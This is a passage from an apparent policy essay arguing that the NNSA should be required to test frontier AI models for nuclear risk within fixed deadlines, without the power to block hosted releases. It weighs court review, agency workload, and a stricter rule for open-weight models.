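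But a voluntary arrangement covers only the companies that agree to it, and either side can end it. Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department on energy, biology and scientific productivity, and the announcement described the nuclear classifier as a past project. Despite the partnership, the department put every use of Claude under review. Courts are also slow to settle such disputes. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the president's order, and Anthropic released models on at least three dates in between.

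NNSA seems able to handle the marking for every company, though people sometimes object that it couldn't test everyone. If five companies each released a model every 28 days, NNSA would have about 65 releases a year to mark. At 50 hours each, that is 3,250 hours, or roughly two full-time specialists. Writing good questions and getting summaries through classification review would take more people, but the total looks small for an agency of NNSA's size.

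The more serious objection is that a law allowing the government to block a release because of a classified verdict would let officials punish a company without showing their reasons. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation makes this risk more than theoretical. She could examine the Pentagon's motives partly because Hegseth and Trump had explained them in public. If a model failed a classified nuclear evaluation, a judge would have much less to examine in open court, although judges can review classified evidence in private.

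The better arrangement therefore depends on whether careless developers or vindictive officials are the bigger danger, and there was some evidence in 2026 that officials are. For hosted models, a sensible compromise would be to require NNSA to test models and report back, without letting it block their release. The developer would hand over each major model, with its filters, before release. NNSA would have to return at least a result by broad category within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and hear the developer's objections. The law would also exempt this testing from any ban on buying or using a company's products, so that a dispute over a military contract couldn't interrupt it.

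Open-weight models would need a stricter rule, because a result that arrives after publication can't protect anyone from the copies already downloaded. Their developers would have to wait for NNSA's answer, but the law would need to let them publish if NNSA missed its deadline. Otherwise the agency could block a model by not replying.
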